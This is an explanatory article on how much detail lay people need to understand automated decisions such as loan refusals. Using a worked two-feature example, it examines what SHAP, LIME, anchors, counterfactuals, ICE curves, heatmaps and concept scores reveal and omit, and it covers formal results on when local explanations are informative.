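# How much detail lay people need to understand automated decisions, and what post-hoc explanations can give them

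## What it means to explain an automated decision to a lay person

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines, from data about that person. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to rank applicants, public agencies to allocate benefits, and online platforms to close accounts. Most of the people affected are lay people, meaning people without training in machine learning. They are often owed an explanation. In the European Union, the Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that data protection law gives them a right to one. The research field of explainable AI, or XAI, develops ways to produce such explanations, but it has been less successful at settling what a lay person has to know to understand a decision.

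Most of what follows uses one imaginary case. A woman applies online for a loan of €10,000. Her application form and a credit bureau supply twenty facts about her, including her income, existing debts, years in her job and missed payments. A neural network turns these facts into a score, which estimates the chance that she will repay. The bank refuses everyone who scores below 0.65. She scores 0.61, so the bank refuses her the loan, and she asks why.

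### Why the network's weights do not answer her

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, typically after replacing a negative sum with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the results of one layer feed the next. To train the network, engineers run it on past loans whose outcomes they know, while a program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to bring the network's scores closer to those outcomes. The weights stay fixed after training, and the trained model is the calculation with those weights, without any rule about income written by someone at the bank.

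Many of the people affected are unfamiliar with even this much. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI about systems that might affect them or their work. One job-seeker, reading a list of sample questions, stopped at the one about training data: "I don't understand the 'trained' part. That's just an input, isn't it?"

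Suppose the bank sent the applicant all its model's weights. A small network with twenty inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,569 of them, counting the constant that each unit adds to its sum. No single weight gives the effect of income. Income enters 64 different sums, the results of those enter 64 more, and because some units output zero for some applicants, the effect of an extra €1,000 depends on everything else in the application. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.7 times one input minus 0.3 times another as an example of a simple model. If the inputs are income and debt, anyone comfortable with school algebra can see that income raises the score and debt lowers it. The applicant could inspect the printed network just as freely as this formula, but she would learn nothing from it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) illustrates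 the general point with an object falling off a table. Everyone can see it fall, but how far they understand the fall depends on how much physics they know. Working through the 5,569 numbers with a calculator wouldn't help the applicant either, because she would only arrive at 0.61 again.

She can instead get a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training by probing the model or building a simpler approximation of it. Many such procedures need no access to the model's weights. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, that submitting chosen inputs and looking at the outputs is often enough. The procedure might raise the applicant's income step by step until the refusal turns into an approval, then report how much more income would have got her the loan,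 which is a counterfactual explanation. Or it might give each of the twenty inputs a number for its contribution to her score, which is a feature attribution. Both are local explanations because they concern one decision, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all applicants.

A post-hoc explanation puts a second algorithm between the applicant and the one that made the decision. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find some irony in addressing a model's complexity by adding another complex layer. They also distinguish two questions that a refused applicant is likely to confuse: why the system denied her credit, and why she is not creditworthy. A post-hoc explanation addresses the first. The model may rely on a proxy that predicts repayment accurately but has no causal connection with it. An explanation that reports this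 proxy is correct, even if it teaches her little about her finances. Deployed systems also usually combine the model with business rules, blacklists and the like. If a blacklist caused the refusal, even a perfect explanation of the model's score would not explain the decision.

### Detail, faithfulness and completeness

An explanation can be detailed in at least three separate ways, so the single scale used by Phillips and colleagues, from sparse to extensive, is too coarse for the applicant's case. An explanation can list more or fewer factors. It can describe each factor more or less precisely ("your income was too low" or "your income was €200 a month too low"). It can also cover a narrower or wider range of cases. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) distinguishes explanations of a single prediction, of a subgroup (a "cohort") and of the whole model.

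The number of factors in an explanation, its precision and its range vary independently. "Your income, your debts and your short time in the job all counted against you" gives three factors with hardly any precision and covers one applicant. "The bank refuses everyone who earns under €1,500 a month" gives one factor with an exact figure and covers every applicant. Neither is simply more detailed than the other. So when an experiment finds that more detail helped or confused people, it matters a good deal which kind of detail the experimenters added.

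Adding detail of any kind also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. An explanation's faithfulness, also called soundness, correctness or fidelity, is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output. Its completeness is how much of the model's working it covers. "Your income lowered your score" is faithful if income did lower the score, but very incomplete because it leaves out the other nineteen inputs. A printout with a figure for each of the twenty inputs covers far more, but is unfaithful if the figures are wrong. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it.

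Sokol and Flach describe how one might measure faithfulness and completeness. The measure of faithfulness is how well the outputs of the explaining procedure agree with those of the model. The measure of completeness is the proportion of all cases to which an explanation applies, so a statement true of 300 applications in 1,000 gets 0.3. This proportion does not account for the number of factors, which is one reason to be careful when two studies both report "completeness".

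An explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead because it is incomplete. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a woman a loan and tells her she would have got it with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. This is true of the model, but the bank leaves out that the model would also have approved her if she were a man. Checking whether the explanation is faithful would not reveal the omission.

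Phillips and colleagues observe, however, that a detailed explanation may accurately reflect the system's process but be of little use to some audiences, while a brief one may be easy to understand but fail to characterise the system. The only way to find out whether a simplification has gone too far is to test the people who read it.

### Four ways to measure understanding

The cheapest test is self-report: ask people whether they understood, usually on a five-point scale.

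Researchers can also test people's understanding by asking them questions about the explanation. Small and colleagues sketch a questionnaire for a loan applicant who has read that the bank rejected her because of her income of €42,000. She has to judge, for instance, whether raising the monthly repayment to €400 would change the decision, and may answer "true", "false", "can't say" or "don't know". The explanation gives her no basis for judging this, so "can't say" is arguably the best answer and shows that she understands the explanation's limits. The researchers would ask separately how confident she is, because a reader who is confidently wrong is worse off than one who is puzzled.

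In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on a case, given the details of the case and usually an explanation. If the applicant understands how the bank's network uses income and debt, she should be able to predict its decision on her neighbour.

The last measure is success at a task, such as getting the decision changed or challenging it. Following people through a real dispute is slow and expensive, so laboratory studies often use a substitute. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes one called counterfactual simulation, in which participants change an attribute of a case to get a different output.

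Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, treat understanding as a collection of abilities, including assessing an output, predicting it, intervening to alter it and explaining it. They give reason to doubt that a person who does well on one of these will do well on the rest. People can learn to predict outputs from inputs by watching enough cases. To intervene, they have to work back from the output they want to the inputs that would produce it, which typically requires knowing which inputs matter. Explaining, unlike predicting or intervening, requires putting that knowledge into words. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, similarly distinguishes comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", knowing how to do something about it. An applicant told that another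 €200 a month would get her the loan knows what to do, but may have no idea what the network's decision would be for anyone else.

Self-reports are also hard to compare because people judge their understanding by different standards. Before Schmude and colleagues explained anything, only four of their 24 interviewees said that they did not understand the system well. An 80-year-old interviewee justified a high rating by how much AI was discussed on late-night television. After half an hour of asking questions and hearing answers, four people rated their understanding higher than before and six rated it lower. Some of the six had probably learned enough to notice what they were missing, so their lower ratings would be a sign of progress. Nine people became more confident in their verdict on the system, but not all of them had raised their rating of their own understanding.

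A recent experiment can show how far the measures diverge, which twenty-four interviews cannot. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, a series of jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Colouring marked the stretch of each curve that had determined its class, much as a feature attribution would. A peak in that stretch meant class A and a valley meant class B, but participants had to work this out over 20 practice rounds with feedback. They then predicted the class of 20 more curves without feedback. There was no real AI, which let the researchers know the true rule and show some groups colouring that was off target by a set amount.

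Participants' ratings of the explanations, including how well they thought they understood the AI, correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with their success at prediction (0.24 at most). The link with prediction was somewhat stronger among people who saw fully correct colouring (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly disappeared in the other groups. In the two groups with the least accurate colouring, where predictions were close to chance, about two in five people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This is a problem for anyone relying on satisfaction surveys, because a refused applicant cannot tell whether her explanation is one of the accurate ones.

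People who predicted the AI's decisions well could not always describe the pattern it used, either. Of the 51 people with fully correct colouring, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of those 23 named it, nine named a wrong one and two named none. The nine may have understood more than they could say, because the shape of an abstract curve is hard to put into words, and Baer and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. The gap could well be smaller for loan applications, which come in more familiar terms. Still, whether those nine people passed would have depended on whether researchers tested only their predictions or only their descriptions of the pattern.

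### What the explanation is for

The most important measure depends on what the applicant or the bank wants from the explanation. Martens and colleagues list five purposes, including improving the model, which is the developers' concern. For the person affected, the relevant purposes are understanding for its own sake, correcting data, recourse, contestation and acceptance. These purposes require different kinds of detail.

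Correcting data takes the least knowledge of the model. If the bank has recorded an income of €24,000 instead of €42,000, the applicant needs to see the figure the system used, but she can correct it without knowing anything about neural networks.

Recourse is the ability to get a better decision by changing one's circumstances. An explanation meant to support recourse needs only a few factors, provided that they are precise and the person can act on them. Sokol and Flach note that a bank customer can change her number of active loans but not her age. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a list of the hundred most influential inputs is less useful to a rejected applicant than learning that $200 more income would be enough.

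Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong, unlawful or unfair, so that whoever made it has to review it. It can require information about a wider range of cases than recourse does. To find out whether her sex counted against her, the applicant must be able to assess how that one attribute affected her own result. Showing that the system treats women worse in general requires evidence about many applicants, and Speith and colleagues assign that job to an outside auditor. The applicant must first know that a system was involved. An interviewee in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, said, "We cannot contest [if] we don't know what is used". Researchers were slow to take up contestation as a goal for explanations, and *Designing for Contestation* (2021) found few papers that proposed it.

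Acceptance is the purpose that most obviously serves the decider, though seeking it need not be sinister. Another interviewee in *Two Means to an End Goal* hoped that explanations would help citizens recognise a decision as inconvenient but acceptable, sparing everyone a pointless appeal. But a soothing explanation can produce acceptance whether or not it is faithful. Self-report is the measure closest to acceptance, and participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment still reported understanding after they had lost the ability to predict.

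Understanding for its own sake is the hardest purpose to define. Forward simulation is probably the best single test of it, because it measures whether people can apply what they have learned to a new case. But the nine good predictors who had the wrong rule suggest that this test is incomplete.

Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is how many factors a lay person needs to know for each of these purposes, how precisely, and over what range of cases. The second is whether post-hoc explanations provide that much detail, faithfully enough for her to rely on it.

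## The main explanation techniques and what each leaves out

Most post-hoc methods change the applicant's data, run the model again and record how the score changes. Even if the model used only twenty facts about her, each with two possible values, there would be 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to report. So every method reports either a small selection of the results or an average of them, and what the applicant can learn depends on which it reports.

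A lending model, f, with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Input A is 1 if the applicant has a stable income and 0 otherwise. Input B is 1 if the applicant has low debt and 0 otherwise. The model gives a score of 1 to people who have both and 0 to everyone else, and the bank approves scores of 0.5 or more. Half of all applicants have a stable income, half have low debt, and the two are independent, so the four combinations are equally common. One applicant has a stable income but high debt (A = 1, B = 0), so she scores 0 and the bank refuses her.

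### SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP is probably the best-known feature attribution method. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the applicant's features, and the payoff is the difference between her score and the average score.

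The calculation needs the model's output when only some of the applicant's features are known. A network can't run with blanks, so the software fills them in with other people's values. The value function v(J) is the model's average output when the features in the set J keep the applicant's values and the rest are filled in this way. To find v for income alone, the software copies her income into many other applicants' forms, runs the model on each and averages the scores. When no features are known, v is the average score, called the base value.

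The software then reveals her features one at a time and records how much v changes at each step. The size of each change depends on the order, so the SHAP value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders. With d features, the formula for feature j is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{j\})-v(J)\bigr)$$

The bracket on the right is the change from adding feature j to the set J. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in J come before j.

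For f, the base value is 1/4, because one combination in four scores 1. If the software reveals A (her stable income) first, v rises from 1/4 to 1/2, because half of the people with a stable income also have low debt. Revealing B (her high debt) then lowers v to 0. In the other order, revealing B lowers v from 1/4 to 0, and revealing A then changes nothing. So A gets the average of +1/4 and 0, which is +1/8, and B gets the average of −1/2 and −1/4, which is −3/8. Adding both to the base value gives 1/4 + 1/8 − 3/8 = 0, her score.

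For the bank's real network, the applicant would usually see a bar chart. Suppose she scored 0.61 and the average score is 0.72. The chart might show −0.09 for her debts, −0.06 for her income, +0.02 for her years in the job and +0.02 for everything else. These add up to −0.11, the difference between her score and the average. But she was refused the loan because her score was 0.04 below the threshold of 0.65, and the calculation doesn't use that threshold.

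The averaging also loses interactions, which occur when the effect of one feature depends on another. In f, a stable income adds one point for someone with low debt and nothing for someone with high debt, but its SHAP value is +1/8, which matches neither. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the Shapley value divides each interaction evenly among the features involved. Taken alone, the applicant's stable income contributes +1/4 and her high debt −1/4. Their interaction contributes another −1/4, because a stable income adds nothing in f without low debt. SHAP assigns half of this to each feature, which gives +1/8 and −3/8, and the reader sees only those totals.

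Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three desirable properties. The numbers sum to the model's output, missing features get zero, and a feature's number never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every case. This is a strong argument for the formula, but the proof assumes a value function, which is a rule for calculating the model's output when only some features are known. One such rule fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which can create absurd applicants, such as a 22-year-old who has held the same job for twenty years. Another averages only over people who share the applicant's known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent,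 which income, age and debt are not. Two banks could therefore use the same model and data, calculate SHAP values without error, and send the same applicant different figures.

### LIME: a simple formula for nearby cases

The other widely used attribution method, LIME, approximates the network with a simple weighted sum that is meant to hold only near the applicant's case (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It creates thousands of variants of the case by switching off features at random, which means deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It then runs the model on every variant and weights each one by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so that variants closer to the original count more. Finally, it finds the weighted sum of at most K features that best matches the model's outputs.

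The reader sees K features with a number for each. If K is 3, the applicant might learn about her debts, income and missed payments, but the explanation omits the other seventeen features. K is based on a judgement about the reader, so it doesn't show how many features the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested making K as large as the user can handle, but kept it constant in their own work.

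The width σ matters just as much, and readers rarely see it. Suppose the program tries all four combinations of A and B on f. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that the fit counts only the applicant's combination and the two that differ from hers in one feature, the best formula gives a stable income no effect and low debt an effect of 1. If all four combinations count equally, each feature gets an effect of 1/2. Both are correct fits to the same model, but the second gives the applicant a score of 1/4 when her actual score is 0, because LIME, unlike SHAP, does not have to reproduce the score it explains.

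LIME's output varies from run to run because it generates variants of the case at random. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) cites work showing that the output stabilizes when there are enough variants. But the explanation is still linear, even if the model is not. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even near the case, and proposed telling users how well the explanation fits. A linear explanation can also produce values above 1 or below 0, which are impossible for a probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, discusses formulas that avoid this, but their weights no longer translate directly into changes in probability.

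### Anchor rules: when the same decision applies to others

A LIME explanation does not show which other cases it holds for. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates this with a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. In a sentence that calls a film "not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive influence. A reader who assumed that "not" had the same influence in "not good" would be wrong. The paper proposes explaining a decision with an if-then rule, called an anchor. The case meets the rule's conditions, and other cases that meet them will almost always get the same decision, whatever their other features are.

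An anchor's precision is the proportion of cases satisfying the rule that receive the same decision as the original case. Its coverage is the proportion of all cases that satisfy the rule. For f, the rule "high debt means refusal" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. To find an anchor, the program starts with an empty rule and adds conditions that are true of the case, testing each candidate rule on sampled cases and keeping the ten best at each step. From the rules that very likely have a precision of at least 95%, it chooses the one with the widest coverage.

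One anchor for a model of online loans was that it predicted a bad loan when the applicant's FICO score (a common American credit score) was 649 or less. A lay person can apply this rule to a neighbour without arithmetic. In an earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) found that two such rules could cover 65% of cases in a model of people's incomes and 81% in a model of hospital readmissions. Simple rules may therefore describe much of a complicated model's behaviour.

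The neat rules come from easy cases, though. When the 2018 paper tested a neural network for each task, the average anchor covered 16.6% of cases for loans but only 1.1% for predictions of re-arrest. Anchors have more conditions and cover fewer cases when the case being explained is close to the boundary between two decisions. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction listed nine of his twelve attributes. The bank's applicant, at 0.61 against a threshold of 0.65, could easily get a similarly long rule.

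Even a short anchor gives conditions under which the model refuses people, but doesn't show that someone who no longer meets them will be approved. For example, "high debt means refusal" no longer applies to someone who pays off her debts, but f still refuses her if her income is unstable. An anchor with 95% precision also doesn't identify the exceptions, so the applicant can't tell whether her neighbour is one.

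### Counterfactual search: what would have changed the decision

An applicant who wants a loan may find it more useful to know what would get her approved than to know the rule that led to her refusal. This was a large part of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's argument in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which made the original case for explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan.

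Wachter and colleagues argued that people can use an explanation without understanding how the system works. Human working memory holds about seven items, so they doubted that anyone could meaningfully convey the logic of a network with millions of weights to a lay person. Companies also had trade secrets to protect. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it describes how the decision depended on facts about the applicant, without revealing how the model works inside. They expected this to help the applicant understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it and show them what to change.

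To find a counterfactual, a program holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data instead. It looks for new data x′ that minimise

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where f now stands for any model, x is her actual data and y′ is the score she needs. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises straying from her real circumstances. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues added up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by the amount that feature typically varies between people. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which makes them easy to read.

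The choice of distance can greatly change the answer, even when the model stays the same. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the law school admission test, the LSAT. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With a distance that ignored the different scales of the features, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum, and an LSAT score of 20.6 to get an average prediction. With the researchers' preferred distance, the student would have needed an LSAT score of 34.9 and no change in grades.

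The data were known to produce models biased against Black students. The counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white as well as raising their LSAT scores, which was evidence that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not mention race. Wachter and colleagues warn that such an omission is not evidence that race was irrelevant. The same is true in Martens and colleagues' example, where the bank did not mention the applicant's sex. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which helps but cannot prove that an attribute never matters.

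A counterfactual also describes a single alternative. If €200 more a month would have got the applicant her loan, she will naturally assume that €400 more would have too, but the explanation doesn't guarantee it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strong counterfactuals, which are the closest cases with a different decision, from weak ones, which are any cases with a different decision. A strong counterfactual at least implies that she would still have been refused after any smaller change, by the chosen measure of distance. Commonly used search programs don't guarantee a strong one.

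Finally, the calculation normally holds all the applicant's other data constant. If she earns the extra €200 by changing employers, her years in the job fall to zero, and the new application may fail. Wachter and colleagues accepted this limitation because they thought it extremely hard to build an accurate model of how people's circumstances affect one another, let alone explain it to lay people. They also wanted counterfactuals to help people spot errors in their data, and one wrong entry need not affect the rest.

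### ICE curves: one feature over its whole range

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve would settle the question about €400. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves to show how a model's output for one case changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The software runs the model on the applicant's form with a range of incomes and plots the scores. She can see on the line graph where her score crosses 0.65 and whether it ever drops back below.

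Goldstein and colleagues improved on an older graph, the partial dependence plot, which averages the curves of everyone in the data. They used 1,000 artificial cases to show how the average can mislead. One feature pushed the outcome up steeply in about half of the cases and down equally steeply in the rest, so the average curve was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect. A bank that publishes an average curve for income could mislead its customers in the same way, even if all its numbers were correct.

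An individual curve removes that averaging, but it still varies only one feature. Even twenty curves for the applicant, each varying a different feature, would not show what happens if her income rises while her debts fall. The curves may also include combinations of feature values that rarely occur, where the model had little or no data to learn from.

### Heatmaps and concepts: explaining decisions about images

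Some decisions depend on images. The bank's app might use a neural network to classify photographs of identity cards as genuine or forged, and it might reject the applicant's. The network's inputs would be pixels, and a list of pixels with a number for each would mean nothing to her.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented a popular way to make a heatmap instead. Image networks of the kind they studied detect visual patterns and record on a grid where each pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last set of grids, which measured 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they used. For each cell, it calculates how much the score for "forged" would change if the cell's value rose slightly, then averages these changes across each grid to get one weight per pattern. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, replaces negative totals with zero and stretches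 the result over the photograph.

The applicant sees a coloured patch over part of her card, such as the corner. Because the method adds the grids together, the patch doesn't show which patterns the network detected, and it could mark a crease, glare or a badly printed hologram. The method also replaces negative totals with zero, which removes the areas that counted in her favour. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that a heatmap could locate a cat in a picture but leave it unclear why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. They combined the heatmap with a sharper method that brought out the stripes and pointed ears. This gives the viewer more detail, but she still has to guess which visible property made the difference.

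Concept explanations name such properties. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the original method, TCAV. To test the concept "glare", an analyst collects pictures with and without glare and records the activity they produce in one layer of the network. A simple classifier then finds the direction in which activity differs between the two sets, and the program calculates how much the "forged" score would rise if activity moved slightly in that direction. The analyst can choose concepts after the network is trained, but the applicant learns only about concepts the analyst thought to test.

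TCAV also doesn't tell her whether glare affected the decision about her own card. In the version that *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes, the score is an average over all the images that the network assigned to the class. It might show that glare generally makes the network more likely to classify a card as forged, even if glare had no effect on her result.

Related concepts are also hard to separate. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives the example of a set of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties both appear almost only in pictures of men. The directions for the two concepts are nearly the same, so a score for neckties may include the influence of beards. Checking that the classifier can recognise neckties does not rule this out, because a classifier can achieve high accuracy by learning something that merely accompanies the concept (*Probing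 the Probes*, 2025). A misleading concept score may be worse for a lay reader than a vague heatmap, since a named concept sounds like a definite reason.

### Two models that produce the same explanation

It might seem that an applicant could make up for these omissions by asking for several explanations, or for more exact ones. The two-feature example shows why this can fail. Take a second model, g, which scores people as follows:

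$$g=\tfrac14+\tfrac14\left(A-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac34\left(B-\tfrac12\right)$$

In g, a stable income always adds 1/4 to the score and low debt always adds 3/4, so the two factors don't interact. The bank again approves scores of 0.5 or more.

| Stable income (A) | Low debt (B) | Score and decision under f | Score and decision under g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, refused | −1/4, refused |
| 1 (the applicant) | 0 (the applicant) | 0, refused | 0, refused |
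| 0 | 1 | 0, refused | 1/2, approved |
| 1 | 1 | 1, approved | 3/4, approved |

The applicant scores 0 under both models, and both have a base value of 1/4. Lundberg and Lee show that, in a model like g, if the features are independent, each feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Her stable income gets 1/4 × (1 − 1/2) = +1/8 and her high debt gets 3/4 × (0 − 1/2) = −3/8, the same SHAP values as under f.

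The counterfactual is also the same. Reducing her debt (B = 1) gets her approved under either model, while giving up her stable income does not. The anchor is the same too, because "high debt means refusal" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50% in both. Even LIME can fail to distinguish the models. If each changed feature cuts a variant's weight to a third, the best linear formula for f has coefficients of 1/4 for a stable income and 3/4 for low debt, as in g. That formula gives 9/16, an approval, for someone with low debt but no stable income, although f refuses that person.

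So the applicant could have a correct SHAP chart, counterfactual and anchor, and still be unable to predict the decision on a neighbour who has low debt but an unstable income. The bank approves him if it uses g and refuses him if it uses f. The difference could affect her too. If she follows the counterfactual and pays off her debts, but loses her permanent job in the meantime, she gets the loan under g but not under f.

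More decimals would not help her, because the SHAP values are exactly 0.125 and −0.375 under both models. The values don't show how the two features work together or what the model does with other people.

Some versions of SHAP can tell f and g apart by reporting interactions separately, which would give −1/4 for f and 0 for g. But twenty features form 190 pairs, not counting groups of three, and the numbers are hard to interpret. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) observes that a negative interaction may mean that one feature switches another off or that the two can substitute for each other. In f, high debt switches off the benefit of a stable income. If a model instead approves anyone with either a stable income or low debt, the interaction for an applicant who has both is also −1/4, but this time because either would have been enough.

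ICE curves would help in this example because they would show the applicant the scores for three of the four combinations, and she could work out the fourth from the base value, which is the average of all four. With twenty features, nobody could work out the missing scores this way. The example is tiny and somewhat contrived, but Günther and colleagues prove much more general results of the same kind.

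There is a modest remedy, which is to say plainly what an explanation leaves open. Sokol and Flach propose that every method come with a list of its caveats, such as an assumption that features are independent. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, call explanations "leaky" when reading them correctly depends on details that the reader doesn't see, and found that lay people often filled such gaps with guesses. For a refused applicant, these are probably the most important gaps:

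| Method | What she receives | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A number for each feature, adding up to the gap between her score and the average | Would my income have counted differently if my debts were lower? |
| LIME | A few features, each with a weight | How different can another person be before these weights stop applying? |
| Anchor rule | A rule that nearly always leads to the same decision | If I no longer fit the rule, will I be approved? |
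| Counterfactual | One set of changes that would have reversed the decision | Which other facts about me affected the decision? |
| ICE curve | A graph of her score as one feature varies | What happens if two things change together? |
| Heatmap | Coloured areas on an image | What was it about this area that mattered? |
| Concept score (TCAV) | The average influence of a named concept on a class of images | Did this concept affect the decision on my image? |

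## Mathematical limits on what a local explanation can reveal

The models f and g, which have only two inputs each, gave the applicant the same explanations but treated her neighbour differently. Mathematicians have since proved that the same thing can happen with realistic models and most of the popular explanation methods. Whether it can happen to a particular reader depends largely on what she knew about the model before she saw the explanation.

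### What makes an explanation informative

Günther and colleagues start from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all models that the applicant considers possible. It might contain every decision tree, or every smooth function of her data. Once she learns her score of 0.61, she can discard every model that would have given her a different score. The rest form a smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. An explanation lets her discard more, leaving the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ of models that give her both the same score and the same explanation.

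If income is the only input, each possible model is a curve on a graph of score against income. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all these curves, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains the ones that pass through the point at her income and a score of 0.61. If the explanation is the slope of the bank's curve at her income, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains only the curves that pass through that point with that slope.

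Almost any explanation discards some curves, but this is of little use if the remaining ones can still do anything elsewhere. So Günther and colleagues look at other people. Pick n people at random, draw a vertical line at each one's income, and note the heights at which a curve crosses the lines. An explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, the lines fall where a curve in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ produces a combination of heights that no curve in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can match. In symbols,

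$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

where S is the random sample and $|_S$ means that only the scores of the people in it count. If this probability is zero, the explanation is uninformative. Whatever the applicant thought possible for those n people before she read it, she has to consider possible afterwards. An explanation that merely repeated her score would be perfectly faithful and would fail this test.

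### Results for each method

The results concern two broad kinds of model, differentiable functions and decision trees. A differentiable function has a slope at every point. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions anyone has to answer. A gradient explanation, the simplest method in the table, reports how steeply the score changes with each feature at the applicant's data.

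| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | A function with limits on its slope and on how quickly the slope changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor rule with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree up to a fixed depth |
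| Anchor rule without exceptions | (no such class found) | A decision tree, even of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | A tree up to a fixed depth, or a function with limited slope if the bank also reports the score at the counterfactual |
| Closest counterfactual | (no such class found) | Any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth |

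The proof for gradients changes a curve only near the applicant's income. Suppose the bank tells her that her score rises by 0.02 for each extra €100 a month, and she concludes that €200 more would take her to 0.65. Take any other curve through her dot, such as one that falls as income rises, and any finite list of other people. If income is measured finely enough, nobody on the list has exactly her income, and the nearest person might be €3 away. We can then replace the part of the curve within €1 of her income with a short piece of the bank's real curve around her dot, joined smoothly to the rest. For a longer list, the replaced part may have to be narrower. The new curve passes through her dot at the reported slope, so it belongs to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Everyone on the list keeps the same score as before the change, so the explanation has ruled out nothing about their scores.

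Limiting the slope doesn't prevent this, because a very small ripple can produce the required slope at the dot without being steep anywhere. What does prevent it is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β for every €100, a raise of z hundred euros must give the applicant a score of at least

$$0.61+0.02\,z-\frac{\beta}{2}z^2$$

With β = 0.004, a raise of €280 guarantees a score just over 0.65, and €400 guarantees 0.658. Raises above about €720 no longer guarantee a loan. Without a value for β, the applicant can't be sure that any raise would help, even if all her other data stay the same.

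Although SHAP uses the model's output for a wide range of imaginary people, a person's SHAP values depend, apart from the overall average, only on imaginary people who share at least one exact feature value with her. If no other real person shares one, a deep enough tree can give everyone else any scores at all without changing her SHAP chart. The tree puts each of the others in a tiny box of their own, then adds one more box with a score that restores the average. Günther and colleagues prove the same for sums of deep one-feature trees, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such sums.

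Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, although for anchors the proof requires rules that don't overlap. If a consumer group gathers SHAP charts from 10,000 customers, it learns 10,000 scores. But if the model could be a tree of any depth, the group learns nothing certain from the charts about customer 10,001.

### Whether more income would raise the score

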